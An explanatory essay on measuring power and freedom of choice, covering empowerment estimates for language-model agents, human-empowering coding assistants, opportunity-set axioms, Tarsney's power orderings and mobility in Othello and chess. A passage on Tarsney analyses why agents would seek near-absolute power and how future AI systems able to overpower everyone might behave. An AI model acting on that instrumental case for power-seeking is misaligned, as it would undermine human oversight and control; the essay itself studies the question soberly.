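Klyubin's definition needs a list of states and the chance of getting from each to the others, which an agent that browses the web doesn't have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a variant called effective empowerment. This variant uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible mixture of actions, and measures how much an observer can learn from each action about a randomly chosen later state. The paper's program, EELMA,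 converts descriptions of actions and situations into lists of numbers, and learns to distinguish the later situation that followed from others drawn at random. This lets it treat two different descriptions of one situation as the same.

They checked it in text versions of small puzzles, where they could calculate the answer directly. On a 5-by-5 grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little effective empowerment. An agent with an open route had more, and one surrounded by boxes it could push had the most. In the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between three rods, positions with the disks spread out scored higher than positions with all of them on one rod. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. In web browsing and tool-use tests, agents with more effective empowerment tended to do better at the tasks.

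The language models in the puzzles were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024 and far behind today's. Interpreting the score is a more lasting problem. An agent that always takes the same best action in each situation scores zero, because an observer learns nothing new from its action. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving the agents many different goals while collecting data. Effective empowerment is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can do many things only if someone has first asked it to do them. Unlike Klyubin's measure, it misses abilities that the agent has but doesn't use, which a safety evaluator might most want to find.

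### Assistants that leave people more choices

An assistant can also raise someone else's empowerment. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Turner and colleagues cite earlier game experiments in which a computer character that maximized the player's empowerment was helpful, and one that minimized it became an opponent.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. These assistants often propose a long block of code that goes wrong partway through, and the programmer accepts it and then has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer typing predictable code has little influence on how the program turns out, so an assistant should write that part and stop at the next real decision.

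Their training rule, Empower, cuts a human-written program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the person.

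In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31 per cent more often and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a larger test, where another language model played the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was 192 per cent higher on average than with an assistant that had received ordinary fine-tuning.

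These results support the rule as a way to build a less annoying assistant. They are weaker evidence for the theory, because the rule measures how predictable the text is, and predictability matches low empowerment only under certain assumptions. For example, a command that deletes the old database after a move to a new one may be the most predictable line in the file, but the programmer may still want to type it themselves.

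A more basic problem appears when the assistant controls what the person can influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with the measure from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which counts the goals a person could attain and discounts unreliable ones. With a typical discount, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success count as much as one certain goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the more goals a person can attain, the more an observer must be able to learn about her goal by watching what happens. What the observer learns can't exceed the information that her actions put into the world, which can't exceed her empowerment.

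The chain holds in one direction only, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee that someone can get what she wants. Suppose an assistant can give her either a panel that sets her wallpaper to any of 1,024 patterns or four buttons that control everything she might want. The panel gives her 10 bits of empowerment and the buttons give her 2, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment will choose the panel. Being able to infer what she wants from the results of her actions isn't enough either. If someone rewires the four buttons so that each produces what another should, an observer can still work out which button she pressed and what she wanted, but she never gets it. Even in random simulated environments that ruled out both failures, the measures agreed about which state was best only about half the time.

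Helping one person can also leave another worse off. An assistant that pushes a crate out of its user's corridor and into a neighbour's raises the user's empowerment and lowers the neighbour's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that earlier work had studied an assistant alone with one user, or had assumed that any bystanders were enemies. It measures a person's loss of agency by the fall in their empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe the same tension among agents that each maximize their own empowerment. In some shared worlds all of them gain empowerment, but in others one agent can gain only what another loses.

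## Comparing two menus: when one set of options is larger than another

In a world without chance, empowerment ranks an agent's positions by the number of outcomes it can reach from each. Welfare economics has a theorem that appears to justify this kind of counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to compare menus, meaning sets of options from which a person will pick one, by how much freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms:

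- Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they rank. This axiom is called independence.

Three assumptions force anyone who accepts them to rank menus by counting the options. All single-option menus tie, two options beat either one alone, and adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank. Suppose a traveller might have a train, a bus, a car or a bicycle. The train alone ties with the car alone, so adding the bus to both shows that the train and the bus tie with the car and the bus. The bus alone ties with the bicycle alone, so adding the car to both shows that the car and the bus tie with the car and the bicycle. The train and the bus therefore tie with the car and the bicycle, and similar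 steps show that all menus of the same size tie. The train and the bus also beat the train alone, so adding the car to both shows that three options beat two.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "the naive principle" and gave an example against it. By their axioms, someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only in a blue car. If both can then also travel in a red car, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other can only choose a car's colour. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar a new option is to those already on the menu.

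Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, holds the axiom about single items more responsible for this result than the other two. He weakened those two so that a new item never reduces freedom and adding the same item to two menus never reverses their order, but the only rankings left were counting and counting up to a cap, beyond which extra items add nothing. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compares a life with enough food and the basic liberties with a life of starvation and severe restrictions. If each is the only item on its menu, the axiom makes the two menus equal. The logarithmic measure of power does the same, assigning zero both to an heir who is certain of a crown and to a prisoner who is certain of a cell.

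### Worth and variety

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a measure of freedom must take account of what people value. In an example Foster adapts from Sen, one menu offers a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another offers a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting the options ranks the two menus equally. Sen proposed that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each item on the second can be paired with a different item on the first that is at least as good. This rule places the first menu above the second, but given a menu with one terrific option and a menu with two dismal ones, it doesn't rank either above the other. According to Foster, when five possible items are in a strict order of merit, Sen's rule leaves about 15 per cent of comparisons undecided.

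van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, accepts that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but thinks they have no bearing on how much of it the person has. This matters for power too. If the amount depends on what an agent wants, then an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say how powerful it is.

Other economists tried to account for variety without using preferences. Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in a space and says that a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region that the existing ones span. Eckehard Rosenbaum similarly measures freedom by the greatest distance between any two options. As van Hees points out, both proposals imply that people who may voice only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also voice everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this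 because she thinks the extremes mainly determine freedom of speech. Van Hees replies that, on this view, a country banning only extreme right-wing opinions would offer less freedom of speech than one allowing only the extremes.

In a later paper, Pattanaik and Xu sorted items into groups of similar ones and counted the groups. This deals with the two cars, but by this count a menu of a blue train and a red bus is as varied as a menu of a blue train and a glass of red wine.

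van Hees tried to build the degree of difference into the independence axiom. If two menus tie and both gain the same new item, the menu that was further from that item should come out ahead. If one menu is already ahead and the new item is at least as far from it as from the other, it should stay ahead. Suppose the distance from an item to a menu is the distance to the nearest thing on it, and the items are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A menu with only the one-week holiday ties with a menu with only the four-week one.

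1. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from the one-week holiday and one week from the four-week one, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Then add the two-week holiday, which is one week from its nearest neighbour on each menu. So {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
2. Now start again and add the two-week holiday first. By the same reasoning {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, and after the three-week holiday joins both menus, {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

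The two results contradict each other, so no ranking can satisfy these rules. Measuring the distance to the furthest item instead of the nearest leads to the same kind of contradiction. The axioms might be at fault, but they only restate the common-sense judgement about the cars.

### Not knowing what one will want

Preferences can also explain why someone would value items that she won't pick. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. She likes every menu at least as much as any smaller menu inside it, and she sometimes prefers two menus combined to either one separately. Someone who already knew her favourite item would never prefer the combined menu to both of the separate ones, because its best item is on one of them.

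Kreps proved that, under one further condition, this person chooses as though she had a list of tastes she might turn out to have and valued each menu A at

V(A) = Σₛ pₛ · max uₛ(x), with the maximum taken over the items x in A.

Here s is a possible taste, pₛ is its probability, and uₛ(x) is what item x would be worth to someone with that taste.

Foster gives an example that fits the formula. Kamala loves Bollywood films, but on some nights she wants dancing and on others she wants fights. A film full of dancing is worth 5 to her in a dancing mood and −5 in a fighting mood. A film full of fights is worth −3 in a dancing mood and 3 in a fighting mood. If the moods are equally likely, a cinema showing only one of these films is worth 0 to her on average. A cinema showing both is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4. A third film, with as much dancing as fighting, is worth 0 in either mood. Adding it to the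 other two gains her nothing, although it raises the number of films from two to three.

This assumes that Kamala knows her mood before she picks a film. If she has to buy the ticket earlier, a cinema with both films is worth 0 on average, the same as a cinema with one. In that case, as Sen pointed out, a cautious person may be glad to have the third film, because it can't turn out badly.

The formula has the same form as POWER, with tastes in place of goals. In Kreps's model the agent doesn't know her own future tastes, while in Turner and colleagues' work the observer doesn't know the agent's goal. So an agent that is sure of its goal may have high POWER because of options it will never use.

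Kreps's formula also gives a sensible answer about the cars. Suppose a traveller doesn't care about colour, and that a train and a car are each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to her, independently of each other. A menu of a train and a red car is then worth 2/3 to her on average, and a menu of a blue car and a red car is worth only 1/2. If the worth of every item were independent and evenly spread, a menu's value would depend only on its size. The economist Kenneth Arrow also measured freedom by this kind of average, and Foster notes that it can reduce to counting options when all preferences are equally likely. So counting is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about a person's tastes, including which items she would regard as much the same.

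Kreps showed only that the person chooses *as though* she were unsure of her tastes. We can't infer the probabilities from her choices. Kamala would rank cinemas exactly the same way if the dancing mood had a chance of one in four, and films mattered twice as much to her in that mood and two-thirds as much in the other. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that if she also chooses among menus of lotteries, we can infer which tastes she considers possible.

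Kreps's further condition is that if adding an item to a menu gains a person nothing, then adding it to a larger menu that includes the first also gains her nothing. A shopper violates this if she doesn't care whether a shop stocks one or two of three coats but prefers a shop with all three. Gorno and Natenzon showed in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one containing it acts like an extreme pessimist about her future tastes. This shopper acts as though she were sure to want whichever coat is missing. She might also just enjoy having all three to choose from, and a later case describes experiments on whether people like having choices for their own sake.

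An observer who can't put probabilities on Kamala's moods can still rank one menu above another if it is at least as good in every mood and better in some. As the number of possible moods grows, he can rank fewer pairs of menus. Foster notes that if she might have any order of preferences, he can rank two menus only when one contains the other.

### Tarsney's orderings

Tarsney starts with containment and allows for chance. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities and each strategy gives one lottery. He then asks which of two positions an agent with random goals would choose. This agent assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, and every range of possible goals has some probability. The agent almost never values all outcomes equally,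 and it breaks ties at random.

He compares positions in four ways:

| Ordering | One position has more power than another if | Chance that a random agent picks it over the other |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other does, and more | More than half |
| Interiority | it also leaves room around each of those lotteries to shift probability toward any outcome | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after swapping outcomes in the other position's lotteries | At least half |
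| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after such a swap | More than half |

Suppose one position leads to outcome 1 for certain, and another lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2. The second position has more power by inclusion. Half of all random agents prefer outcome 2, so they choose the second position. The rest like outcome 1 at least as much, so they are indifferent between the positions and toss a coin. Agents therefore choose the position with more options 75 per cent of the time.

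As an example of interiority, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and another lets the agent raise any one outcome to 40 per cent, with the other two at 30 per cent each. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another does better in the second position. Money can work like this, because it improves an agent's chances whatever the agent's goal.

Tarsney admits that these two results are simple, but points out that they also show when agents will accept a risk to gain power. In the interiority example, an agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.5 on average in the first position and 0.55 in the second, so it would accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent of its worst outcome to be in the second position. If a position is larger only by inclusion, an agent that gains nothing from the extra lotteries would accept no risk to get there.

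But few real choices involve one position that contains the other. Permuted inclusion covers more cases by treating outcomes as interchangeable, as in the argument of Turner and colleagues about swapping rewards. It also predicts less. Tarsney gives this example:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then the first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
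| Down, then the second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery reached by going up into the first lottery reached by going down. Going down therefore offers a copy of everything going up offers, plus another lottery. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so only the agent's preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, because going down gives it at most a 1/3 chance of that outcome, and an agent that prefers outcome 2 goes down. Each preference is equally likely, so a random agent goes down only half the time.

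The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, going down is worth about 0.53 on average and going up 0.50. A position can therefore be worth more on average without more agents choosing it, as in the graph where an agent could go north or north-east.

### Pairs that no ordering can rank

None of the four orderings ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no ordering can do so while predicting what random agents will choose. His proof compares the power to prevent one outcome with the power to promote one. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

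| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of promoting one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth | 1 | 11/12 |
| Wants one outcome and cares about no other | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Most agents in a population will choose to rule an outcome out if most are easy to please, or to promote one if most are hard to please. Both kinds of population satisfy Tarsney's conditions for random goals, or come as close as one likes, so those conditions don't determine which position agents will usually choose. Any ordering that ranks one position above the other will be wrong about one of the populations.

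If the worth of each outcome is independent and evenly spread, POWER gives promoting an average worth of about 0.57 and ruling out about 0.55. But that ranking depends on the choice of distribution, and one with more easy-to-please agents would reverse it. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that uses no information about how agents get their goals must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

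He thinks prediction gets easier near the top of the scale. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power includes the options of every other position, so no agent can do better elsewhere, whether it is easy or hard to please. Power that is close to absolute is nearly as attractive. Agents with a good chance of getting it will therefore tend to want it, unless they expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

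Tarsney applies this to future AI systems. If some of them could overpower everyone else, we could predict a good deal about what they would do from the fact that power is useful for most goals. That fact may be of little help if they live among many strong rivals, as people do now, because seeking power is then risky and rules out things that many agents want, such as a quiet private life.

Someone can have absolute power in this sense without ruling anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other topping by suggesting it. They therefore all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. This would be impossible if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way.

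### Is a newborn the most powerful person?

The number of futures that might still happen to a person is a poor measure of their power. That number can only fall with age, because life is finite and almost every decision rules something out. By this measure, a newborn would be more powerful than any adult, even though a newborn depends on others to be fed.

One reply is that the newborn can't choose most of those futures, because its parents, schools and luck will decide much of what happens to it. Like the robot in a gust of wind, it has little control over where it ends up, so its empowerment over any short period is low. It also scores low on the version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows, because it knows hardly any, but not on the version that assumes an agent will always find the best policy.

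A stronger reply is that a person's future depends partly on chance. If nothing depended on luck and each person made all of their own choices from birth, a newborn's options would include those of every position it could later reach, and even Tarsney's first ordering would rank it as at least as powerful as the adult it becomes. But suppose that a child who sets out to become a surgeon succeeds one time in a hundred. A surgeon can almost certainly operate next week, and no strategy available at birth makes operating that likely. The surgeon can no longer become an Olympic gymnast, so neither set of options contains the other and inclusion doesn't rank the two.

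Measures that discount unreliable goals can rank an adult's options above a newborn's. If a measure squares each goal's probability, 10,000 goals with a one-in-a-hundred chance count as much as one certain goal. There are many goals a newborn has a small chance of reaching, but an adult with a job, savings and a few skills has thousands of things she can reliably do within a week.

Power may fall with age, at least from the prime of life onward, because people use it up. A woman of ninety may have fewer options than she had at thirty because she used the others to raise a family and run a business. This doesn't support the claim about newborns, who have not yet had a chance to build up the abilities she had at thirty.

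The objection holds only where it concerns time. An eighty-year-old billionaire can bring about far more in the next year than a healthy twenty-year-old with no money, but the twenty-year-old can do things forty years from now that the billionaire can't, however rich. Anyone who says which of them has more power has to say over what period. People who pick the billionaire without hesitating are probably thinking of the next few years, or of all the people who do what he tells them.

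## Othello and chess: having more moves as a sign of winning

Comparing the power of a billionaire and a twenty-year-old is hard, partly because nobody can list their options or declare a winner. In a board game, the rules determine each player's legal moves and who has won, so anyone with enough game records can check whether the player with more options tends to win. The number of legal moves a player has is called mobility, and for decades people who wrote Othello and chess programs treated a lead in mobility as a sign of a good position.

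### Thirty-two discs to two

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. Players must move if they can and otherwise miss their turn. When neither can move, the player with more discs wins.

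Othello beginners usually try to flip as many discs as they can, but this can lose badly. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes a game between Rosenbloom's program IAGO and The Moor, a program that had beaten the world champion in a single game the year before. The Moor led by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but lost 51 to 13.

The Moor's discs were a handicap because a legal move must flip opposing discs. With only two black discs on the board, White had very few places to play, while Black could flip white discs in almost every direction. Discs next to empty squares do the most harm, since they give the opponent somewhere to move. Another of IAGO's opponents built a wall of such discs across the top of the board and then could not play in the top half until IAGO broke through.

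Having few moves is dangerous because it can force a player to give up a corner. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, since no line has squares on both sides of it, and it protects its neighbours along the edge. Playing on the square diagonally next to an empty corner usually lets the opponent take that corner. A player with plenty of moves can avoid that square, but a player with few runs out of safe moves and has to play there. In the game with the wall, every move open to IAGO's opponent after move 32 gave up a corner, and IAGO won 60–3.

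A player can also run out of moves altogether. At a tournament in June 1980, an early version of IAGO played Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion. This version scored discs by the value of their squares and ignored mobility. Late in the game, Inoue made six moves in a row while IAGO had no legal moves, and he won 43–21.

Holding few discs isn't a sound goal either. In one position that Rosenbloom reproduces, Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, and both give White a corner.

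### How Othello programs weighed mobility

IAGO looked ahead about six moves on average and then scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of four terms: the safety of discs on the edges, the safety of discs in the interior, current mobility, and potential mobility, which measured how many discs lay next to empty squares. Each term ran from −1000 to 1000. At move 30 the weights were about 499, 36, 105 and 99, so a large gain on the edges outweighed any lead in moves. The term for current mobility was

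1000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2),

where p counts the player's moves and o the opponent's, and a square that only one of them can use counts double. Rosenbloom chose a ratio because he thought a lead of 4 moves to 1 was worth more than a lead of 15 to 11. The formula gives 428 for the first and 142 for the second.

In January 1981 IAGO won all eight of its games at a tournament of twenty programs. Jonathan Cerf, the world champion by then, wrote that the best programs there were at least equal to the best human players. That record is evidence for the whole program, not just its mobility terms, since Rosenbloom had also rewritten how IAGO judged edges and moved it to a faster computer. Speed was probably not decisive, because at the 1980 tournament the two worst programs looked 7 or 8 moves ahead and the better ones only 4 or 5.

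IAGO counted every legal move as equally good, and nearly lost the tournament because of it. At move 42 against a program called Aldaron, it had eleven legal moves, but seven of them immediately gave up a corner. IAGO rated its position as good until its search reached the bad moves, and then the rating collapsed. IAGO won 34–30 only because Aldaron made a mistake at move 59.

Later programs still used mobility but stopped relying on hand-picked weights. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan's program BILL, from the 1980s, learned from a large set of games how to combine mobility with its other measures. In 1989 it beat Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American player, by 56 to 8.

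*Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) lists mobility among the most important features of an Othello position and says that having fewer moves than the opponent is dangerous because it makes losing a corner more likely. Buro's program, Logistello, accounted for mobility without counting moves. It looked up the contents of each row, column and longer diagonal, along with patterns at the corners and edges, in tables of about 1.2 million weights fitted to several million positions from games it had played against itself. The contents of the lines reflect mobility because a move is legal only if it traps opposing discs along a line through the chosen square. For example, Black can play at the empty end of a row that runs black, white, white, empty, and the table gives that row's usual value at that stage of the game. In August 1997 Logistello beat the world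 champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 on an ordinary PC.

### Ten moves for a pawn

The mathematician Claude Shannon had put mobility into a formula for chess long before. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring a position P by

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of three kinds of badly placed pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. A lead of ten moves is therefore worth one pawn. Shannon called the last two coefficients rough estimates. He warned that principles of this kind are only statistically valid, and that probably every one has counterexamples.

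The psychiatrist Eliot Slater checked the mobility term against master games. In 78 games that ended with a winner by move 40, he found that both players had more moves available as they brought their pieces out and fewer as they exchanged them. The number of moves a player has is therefore a poor guide to who is winning. The difference between the two players' numbers was a better guide, because it grew steadily in the winner's favour. Empowerment counts only the outcomes that an agent itself can reach, so it would miss this difference.

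For *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater (1950) also took 380 games in which neither player was ahead in pieces at move 20. He measured White's lead in moves, M, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the result as White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games. The figures lay close to the line

result = 0.086 + 1.658M.

The scale of M is consistent with a lead in moves divided by both players' total moves. On that reading, if White has 33 moves and Black 27, M is 0.1 and the expected result is 0.25, compared with 0.09 when the players have equally many moves. The six-move lead is therefore worth about 0.16. In Slater's games, being a pawn up at move 20 was worth about 0.24, so the lead was worth roughly 0.7 of a pawn. Shannon had guessed 0.6.

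Slater then tested how well mobility sorts games into wins, draws and losses. He counted one error point for calling a win a draw and two for calling it a loss. Random guesses gave 89 points per hundred games, ranking games by mobility at move 20 gave 63, and using mobility and pieces together gave 55. He admitted that this was not very efficient, though some of the error is unavoidable because masters also lose good positions. We also can't conclude from these results that having more moves causes wins, since a stronger player may get more moves and win because of other things they do well. A program told to maximize moves might bring its queen out early, which adds many legal moves but exposes the queen to attack.

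Slater thought the idea might apply to many other contests, "from draughts to war". In chess the connection is direct, since checkmate leaves the opponent without a legal move. But if the opponent has no legal move and the king is *not* under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate.

### Influence and territory in Go

Counting legal moves doesn't help to tell who is winning in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround empty areas. Nearly every empty point is a legal move for both players, so for most of the game each has a couple of hundred moves and neither has many more than the other.

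Go players distinguish territory from influence. Territory is empty space that a player has more or less secured, and it counts towards the final score. Influence is the effect of strong stones that face open parts of the board. It scores nothing by itself but makes later fights there easier to win. Many standard corner sequences give one player the corner and the other a wall of stones facing outward. The wall is worth a lot if there is space in front of it and little if the opponent already has safe stones there. It is much like an option, and a player who never uses it to attack has given up the corner for little in return.

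Go players speak of *aji*, the possibilities that remain around stones that look dead. Strong players avoid settling such an area early for a small gain, because one of these possibilities may become useful later.

People can overvalue influence. Most Go players used to think it was a mistake to invade a corner very early, underneath an opponent's stone, because it gave the opponent a wall. DeepMind's program AlphaGo did it often, and professional players began to copy it in 2017.

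### Games a program has never seen

General game-playing programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and have to play it shortly afterwards, so nobody can tune them for that game. This makes them a test of whether mobility is useful in games at large. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, built an evaluation from three quantities that a program can estimate for any game: the payoff P if the game stopped now, the probability T that it is about to stop, and what he calls control,

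C = (own moves − opponent's moves) / (largest total of both players' moves).

His example is cylinder checkers, a form of draughts on a board whose sides join up, in which the payoff depends on who has more pieces. By playing random games, the program estimated that each extra ordinary piece adds 0.042 to control and each extra king 0.087. Nobody had told it that kings are about twice as mobile, although they are, since a king can move backwards as well as forwards. It then combined the quantities as

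v = T·P + (1 − T)·[0.659(50 + 50C) + 0.341P].

The weights 0.659 and 0.341 reflect how steadily control and payoff change from one position to the next. If Red is one ordinary piece ahead with 30 steps left, the payoff is 60, control is 0.042 and T is 0.023, so v is about 54.9. As the end approaches, T rises and the payoff counts for more.

Clune's programs won the first annual competition and came second to Fluxplayer in the next. According to Clune's 2011 dissertation, they finished first or second in three competitions in a row. In *Fluxplayer*, Schiffel and Thielscher describe how their program also builds its evaluation from the rules alone. By Clune's account, it scores a position by how nearly it satisfies the rules' definition of winning and how close the game is to ending, without counting moves. So mobility was useful, but a good program could do without it.

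Another approach soon overtook both. Haufe, Michulke and colleagues, who worked on Fluxplayer, note that a program can also judge a position by simulating many games from it. CadiaPlayer used a method of this kind to win the 2007 and 2008 competitions. A program that can see how often simulated games from a position end in wins has less need for a sign of winning such as mobility.

### A substitute for search

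A player who could follow every line of play to the end would not need to consider mobility. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves and that a full search from the start would cover 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A program must therefore stop searching at some point and guess how good the position is. The number of legal moves is quick to count and gives a clue to whether a good move will be available later.

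The n/(n+1) formula for the average value of the best of n independent options gives a rough estimate of how much a lead in available moves matters. The best of four moves is worth 0.80 on average and a single move 0.50, so a lead of 4 to 1 is worth 0.30. The best of fifteen is worth 0.94 and the best of eleven 0.92, so a lead of 15 to 11 is worth only 0.02. This supports Rosenbloom's preference for a ratio. But moves in a real game are not independent. Seven of IAGO's eleven moves against Aldaron would have lost a corner, which left it four real choices.

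### When having to move is the problem

Unlike the holder of a call option, who can choose not to use it, a chess player has to move on every turn. A player who would be fine if allowed to pass, but whose every move makes things worse, is in *zugzwang*. This happens to whichever player has to move if White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king protects its own pawn. Either player would have five legal moves on their turn, all of which take the king away from its pawn. Shannon's formula scores the position as exactly equal, but whoever has to move loses the pawn and then the game.

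Shannon argued that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning move in the starting position, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either. Nobody has proved that White can always get at least a draw in ordinary chess, where White must move.

The value of mobility in Othello comes largely from the same obligation to move. If players could pass whenever they liked, a player with few moves could wait instead of giving up a corner. A spare move is valuable partly because it lets a player wait. Having one legal move can even be worse than having none, since a player with no legal move passes safely and keeps the corner that a single bad move would give away. In Go, where passing is legal, having to move is almost never a problem.

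### Giving up moves and pieces to win

A lead in pieces or moves can also not matter when one player can force the result. In a well-known chess pattern, Black's king is on h8, behind pawns on g7 and h7 and next to a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and checks with the queen on g8. The king can't take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook must. White is now a queen down, about −9 by Shannon's formula, but wins on the next move by playing the knight to f7, because Black's own rook and pawns block the king's escape. Shannon therefore recommended applying the formula only to quiet positions, after the search has followed captures and checks to their end.

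Othello players sacrifice corners in the same way. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Cerf let Takuya Mimura take a corner in order to secure three sides of the board, and won 44–20. IAGO gave up three corners in its win over The Moor.

### Programs that learn what to value

The strongest chess programs no longer use handwritten evaluations like Shannon's. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. It used a neural network to estimate who was winning, and no one gave it a term for mobility. Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, had long had such a term, which counted the squares each piece could usefully reach, excluding those that enemy pawns guarded. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the handwritten evaluation completely in the version released in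 2024.

Mobility still seems to matter in neural-network evaluation. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well familiar chess concepts, including Stockfish's old mobility score, accounted for AlphaZero's evaluations of positions at different points in its training. Early on, the evaluations mostly followed the count of pieces, and mobility and king safety became important predictors only later. This is weaker evidence than finding a move counter inside the network, because a concept can predict a network's output without the network computing it. The result fits Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's 2019 book on AlphaZero's games, which describes a style that keeps its own pieces active while restricting the opponent's.

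### Othello solved

Near the end of an Othello game, programs can calculate the best result exactly instead of estimating it. IAGO could search about the last fifteen moves completely, and *OLIVAW* (2021), which introduced an Othello program that learned without human knowledge, gives a figure of 20 to 30 for the best conventional programs. From that point, a program can choose the moves that lead to the best result, and the number of moves available to each player no longer matters.

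*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) extended this back to the first move. Takizawa selected 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose results would together settle the game. To prove those results, he used a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program, to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. The proof covers enough positions for a program to never lose from the start, but not every possible position, and the program may fail to punish an opponent's blunder. Takizawa thinks a computing error that would overturn the result is extremely unlikely, and he published the program so that others can check it.

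The estimates were still useful here, because a search goes faster if it tries the most promising moves first, but they couldn't replace the proof. Much of the computing time went into positions that Edax already rated as clearly won or lost, and some of these took surprisingly long. Takizawa suspects that Edax makes systematic errors about positions that rarely come up in real games. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) found a similar problem on a much smaller scale. It proved that chess on a board of 25 squares is also a draw, and found positions that Stockfish's evaluation, then still handwritten, got wrong.

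## France in May 1940: reserves and freedom of action in war

A program that can search an Othello game to the end has no use for spare moves. Generals, by contrast, can't see the whole battlefield, both sides move at once, and a division may need days to get where its commander wants it. Armies therefore hold back a reserve, meaning troops who have no task in the battle yet and can still go to any of several places. A reserve is an option, but the soldiers in it aren't fighting.

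### The army that went to Breda

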